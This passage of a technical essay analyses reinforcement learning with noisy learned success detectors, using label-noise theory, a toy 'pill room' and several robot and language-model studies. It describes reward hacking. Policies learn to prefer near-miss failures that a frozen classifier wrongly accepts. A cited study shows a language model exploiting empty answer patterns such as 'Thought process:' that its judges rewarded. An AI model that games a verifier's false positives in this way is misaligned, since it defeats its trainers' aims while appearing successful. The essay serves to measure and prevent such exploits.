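Some robotics researchers instead try to anticipate the mistakes. In *PAKT* (2026), a person controls the robot before training to collect about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure for each task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or is touching the wrong slot. The classifier then stays frozen throughout reinforcement learning, so these images protect against the near misses the designers thought of but not against any the policy discovers later.

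*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) also used a frozen vision-language model as the reward for attempts generated by a learned video simulator. The method raised success on real robots by 24 to 30 per cent, so a frozen reward model can be good enough for a limited amount of training.

Retraining does not remove every exploitable mistake. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers fine-tuned a language model judge on strings it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But a new search found strings the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

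### What label-noise theory says about the matrix

A designer may not need the matrix. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels whose flip probability varies between inputs. If that probability is always below one half, and is the same for successes and failures that look the same, then the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. This is because an input's probability of being labelled a success stays on the same side of 50 per cent as its probability of being one.

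To choose the better of two options, an agent needs more than acceptance rates that fall on the correct side of one half. Suppose option A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and has a flip rate of 0.3, while option B succeeds 70 per cent of the time and has no noise. The detector accepts A in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of episodes and B in 70 per cent. Both rates are correctly above one half, but the agent learns to choose B even though A succeeds more often.

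Menon and colleagues prove that noisy labels preserve the ranking if the noise increases with the ambiguity of the input and the difference between the two flip rates meets a further condition. This is a reasonable model of human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on hard cases. It does not fit the blue pill, which the classifier gets wrong every time even though it is a clear failure to anyone who can see its colour.

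Estimating the matrix for each input is harder. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which 70 per cent of the labels for an input are positive. The input could be a success with certainty, with flip rates of 0.3. It could also be a success with probability 0.7, with an FNR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.233, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7. Reading labels one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, however many labels there are.

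They prove that three independent, informative labels per input are necessary and sufficient. For a success classifier, the three unknowns are the probability of success, the FPR and the FNR. Two labels from the same source can contain zero, one or two acceptances, and the frequencies of these results give only two independent numbers, so a third label is needed to give three. Even then, the solution is unique only up to swapping success and failure, so the designer still has to assume that J is positive, the same assumption that rules out the mirror image in the no-free-lunch theorem.

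Repeated verdicts from a frozen classifier do not count as extra labels. Adding different classifiers may help less than expected because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading language model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Another option is to use the labels of similar inputs. This works if each input shares its true label and its error rates with its two nearest neighbours. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite tests in which over 99 per cent of inputs shared a true label with both neighbours when similarity was measured with a model trained on clean labels, and around 80 per cent did when the model was trained on noisy labels. The closest neighbour of a near miss may be a real success. If the neighbours are other blue pills, the classifier will probably make the same mistake on all of them, so their labels are not independent.

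### Separate matrices for separate regions

Instead of one matrix per input, the designer could use one per region. Suppose one region contains all episodes that end with a pill in the agent's hand, and another contains the rest. Every failure in the pill region is at N, so the FPR there is 1, the FNR is 0.1 and J is −0.1. The surrogate formula gives

acceptance: (1 − 1) / (−0.1) = 0 and rejection: −1 / (−0.1) = 10

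A blue pill, which the classifier always accepts, now earns 0. A red pill earns 10 in one episode out of ten, for an average of 1. The other region contains only failures, so the designer can set their reward to 0. Correcting the reward therefore takes two matrices instead of one, and it works even though the classifier is worse than chance in the pill region. The correction makes rewards much noisier, since the reward for a success now has a variance of 9. If the classifier also accepted every red pill, J in that region would be zero and no correction would exist.

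The method requires regions in which all failures share one FPR. Another kind of near miss in the pill region, which the classifier accepts only half the time, would make that region's matrix wrong. The designer must also know which region each episode belongs to and have true labels from every region. The need for true labels is consistent with the limit that Im and Grigas proved for learning from noisy labels alone.

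Liu, Cheng and Zhang show that informative features of the input can replace true labels. If the groups are known and the inputs within each group share a matrix, one noisy label per input is enough, provided that the input also has at least two informative features that are independent of each other given the true outcome. If the groups are hidden, the number of features required rises to 2 × (number of groups) × (number of classes) − 1, which is seven for two groups and two outcomes. In the pill room, suitable features might be readings of the pill's colour and weight. But such features are additional detectors, and a designer who had them could use them to improve the reward directly.

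Two other methods assume that the noise varies more smoothly across inputs. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds each input's matrix as a weighted mixture of a few shared matrices, which it learns from anchor points (inputs whose true label is certain). *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar inputs have similar matrices. Its method outperformed earlier ones on four synthetic and two real datasets.

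Cheng and colleagues' assumption suits near misses better than the earlier rule that similar states have similar true rewards, because red-pill and blue-pill images can share a matrix even though their true rewards differ. But someone still has to provide the anchor points, and a designer with confirmed blue-pill failures could add them to the classifier's training data instead, as in *PAKT*.

### Beating chance against every reachable failure

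The classifier in the pill room has an average J of 0.80. For the blue pill alone, its J is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and this value determines which pill the agent prefers. Robometer, a real robot detector, shows the same pattern. It was good at telling successes from failures overall, but at its published success threshold it accepted wrong-drawer failures more often than successes, giving a J of −0.16 for that comparison.

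Most evaluations report an average, and the average is informative if all failures have similar acceptance rates. Otherwise J has to be positive for each failure that the policy can reach. Even this is not enough when the agent discounts later rewards. For single-verdict episodes, G comes out ahead of N only if

γ^(steps to G) × acceptance rate at G > γ^(steps to N) × acceptance rate at N

Suppose G is 15 steps further away than N and the classifier accepts G 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the classifier has to accept N for the agent to prefer N.

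| Discount factor γ | N wins above an acceptance rate of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 |

With γ = 0.95, the agent can prefer the blue pill even though the classifier usually rejects it.

If the errors depend only on the true reward, the surrogate removes this problem because every failure then earns zero on average. The surrogate does not help in the pill room, where N still earns more than G after the correction.

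The threshold can be far lower if the detector checks every step and the episode ends at the first acceptance. An agent can then wait beside the blue pill until the detector makes a mistake. If each check accepts with probability p, independently of the others, the value of waiting, measured from arrival, is

p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.2, this is 0.96. If N is 5 steps away and G is 20, the agent values N at 0.91 and G at 0.82. N has the higher value for any p above about 0.06. A frozen classifier that happened to reject the scene would be safer here, because waiting would never change its output.

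### Instructions about order and history

An agent told to "press the switch, then take the red pill" can do these in the wrong order and still end up with the switch on and the red pill in its hand. The final state is the same as for the correct order, but the true reward is 0 instead of 1. Everitt and colleagues' model assigns one true reward to each state, and Wang and colleagues' assigns one to each combination of state, action and next state, so neither can describe this task if the state records only the present scene.

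The majority vote then fails even with a perfect detector. Suppose the detector uses the whole video, and 60 per cent of the episodes that end in the same state have the right order. The detector correctly accepts those episodes and rejects the rest. The estimator uses only the final state, so it takes the majority verdict of 1 as the true reward for every episode. It therefore counts the correct rejections as false negatives and gives an FNR of 0.4 instead of 0.

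The surrogate remains valid because its derivation uses only the episode's true outcome and the detector's error rates. A policy gradient method that scores whole episodes, such as REINFORCE, therefore still follows the correct gradient on average. Language models satisfy the premise when the state is the prompt and everything written so far.

Q-learning regains its guarantee if the designer adds a memory of the relevant events to the state. In this task, one extra variable that records progress is enough, although it multiplies the number of states. An instruction with ten jobs that the agent may do in any order needs up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory values. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples is proportional to the number of states, so this memory could make learning about a thousand times slower. The no-free-lunch theorem also still applies, because the enlarged problem is an ordinary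 MDP in which every true reward may still be possible.

Giving the agent memory doesn't help a classifier that receives only the last image. The classifier accepts the correct and incorrect orders of a two-part task equally often, so J is zero for that comparison and no correction to its output can distinguish them. Classifiers that receive more than the last image can also miss errors in order. Huang and colleagues found that similarity models gave high scores to trajectories whose two parts were in the wrong order.

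### Measurements that would test the premises

A designer can test the second premise by scoring the same failed recordings twice. If the FPR is 0.1 and every recording has the same independent chance of a mistake, the detector accepts about 1 per cent of the recordings both times. If its errors are frozen, it accepts 10 per cent both times. For results in between, the persistent share of the error is

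(share accepted both times − FPR²) / (FPR − FPR²)

If the detector accepts 4 per cent of the recordings both times, the share is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.33. Any value clearly above zero means that the detector is more likely to wrongly accept some recordings than others. Recording the same physical outcome again, with slightly different lighting and position, shows whether the mistake is specific to one image or recurs with the same outcome.

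Measuring the error rate separately for each type of failure tests the first and fifth premises. Near misses may be rare in an ordinary sample, so the designer should produce them on purpose. Two hundred random failures might include only a handful of one type of near miss, too few to estimate its error rate well. If the designer produces 60 independent examples of that type and the detector rejects them all, its false positive rate for the type is below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For instructions about order, the designer can record attempts that reach the same final state through different sequences of steps.

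How often the policy produces each failure also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two measurements in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy produces the pattern × FPR for that pattern

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with language model judges as the only source of reward. The judges sometimes accepted empty answer patterns, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured each judge's false positive rate for 14 patterns and sampled the starting model 4,000 times on each set of problems to see how often it produced these patterns.

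The model exploited patterns in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. That pattern had the highest false positive rate (FPR) in only six of the 12 runs and was the most common in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs. The model exploited patterns only on hard problems, where real successes were rare and GRPO therefore gave an accepted pattern more weight.

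The experiment was somewhat artificial, because Lyu and colleagues added these patterns to the fine-tuning data to make them more frequent. The original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit. In some runs, a pattern with a higher FPR later replaced it, so one audit before training was not enough.

The same calculation gives an early warning in the pill room. If the agent succeeds in 5 per cent of 256 episodes and a tenth of its failures end at N, it collects about 24 rewards for blue pills and 12 for red ones. Comparing N with G requires no threshold, so it does not rely on the value of 1.92, which may not apply to robots.

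Repeating the audit on the current policy's behaviour tests the third premise. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The audit needs true labels from a person or a much better detector, because the classifier's persistent mistakes cannot be found from its verdicts alone. For the pill room, the audit should also keep N and E separate, because the pooled rates gave the wrong correction at every stage.

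| Premise | Verdict for learned success classifiers | When the guarantee can survive | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend only on the true reward | Usually false, because near misses fool the classifier more often | The classifier accepts every failure less often than success, with one undiscounted verdict per episode | FPR for each type of failure |
| Errors are new at each query | False for a deterministic classifier on identical inputs, partly true with varied images or sampled verdicts | The classifier is right more often than wrong about each outcome | Score recordings twice and record the same outcome again |
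| Error rates stay fixed | Often false, though Zhang found no growth in false positives | The policy cannot learn to repeat the mistakes, or new labels correct them | Audit the current policy at intervals |
| The designer can know the matrix | False from one frozen classifier's verdicts alone | True labels are available for each region with its own error rates | Label a sample from every region |
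| The detector beats chance | Often true on average, sometimes false for a particular near miss | G has the highest discounted acceptance rate | Compare G with each reachable failure |
| True reward depends on the current state | False for instructions about order unless the state includes memory | The state records the relevant history, or the method scores whole episodes | Compare attempts with the same ending but different histories |
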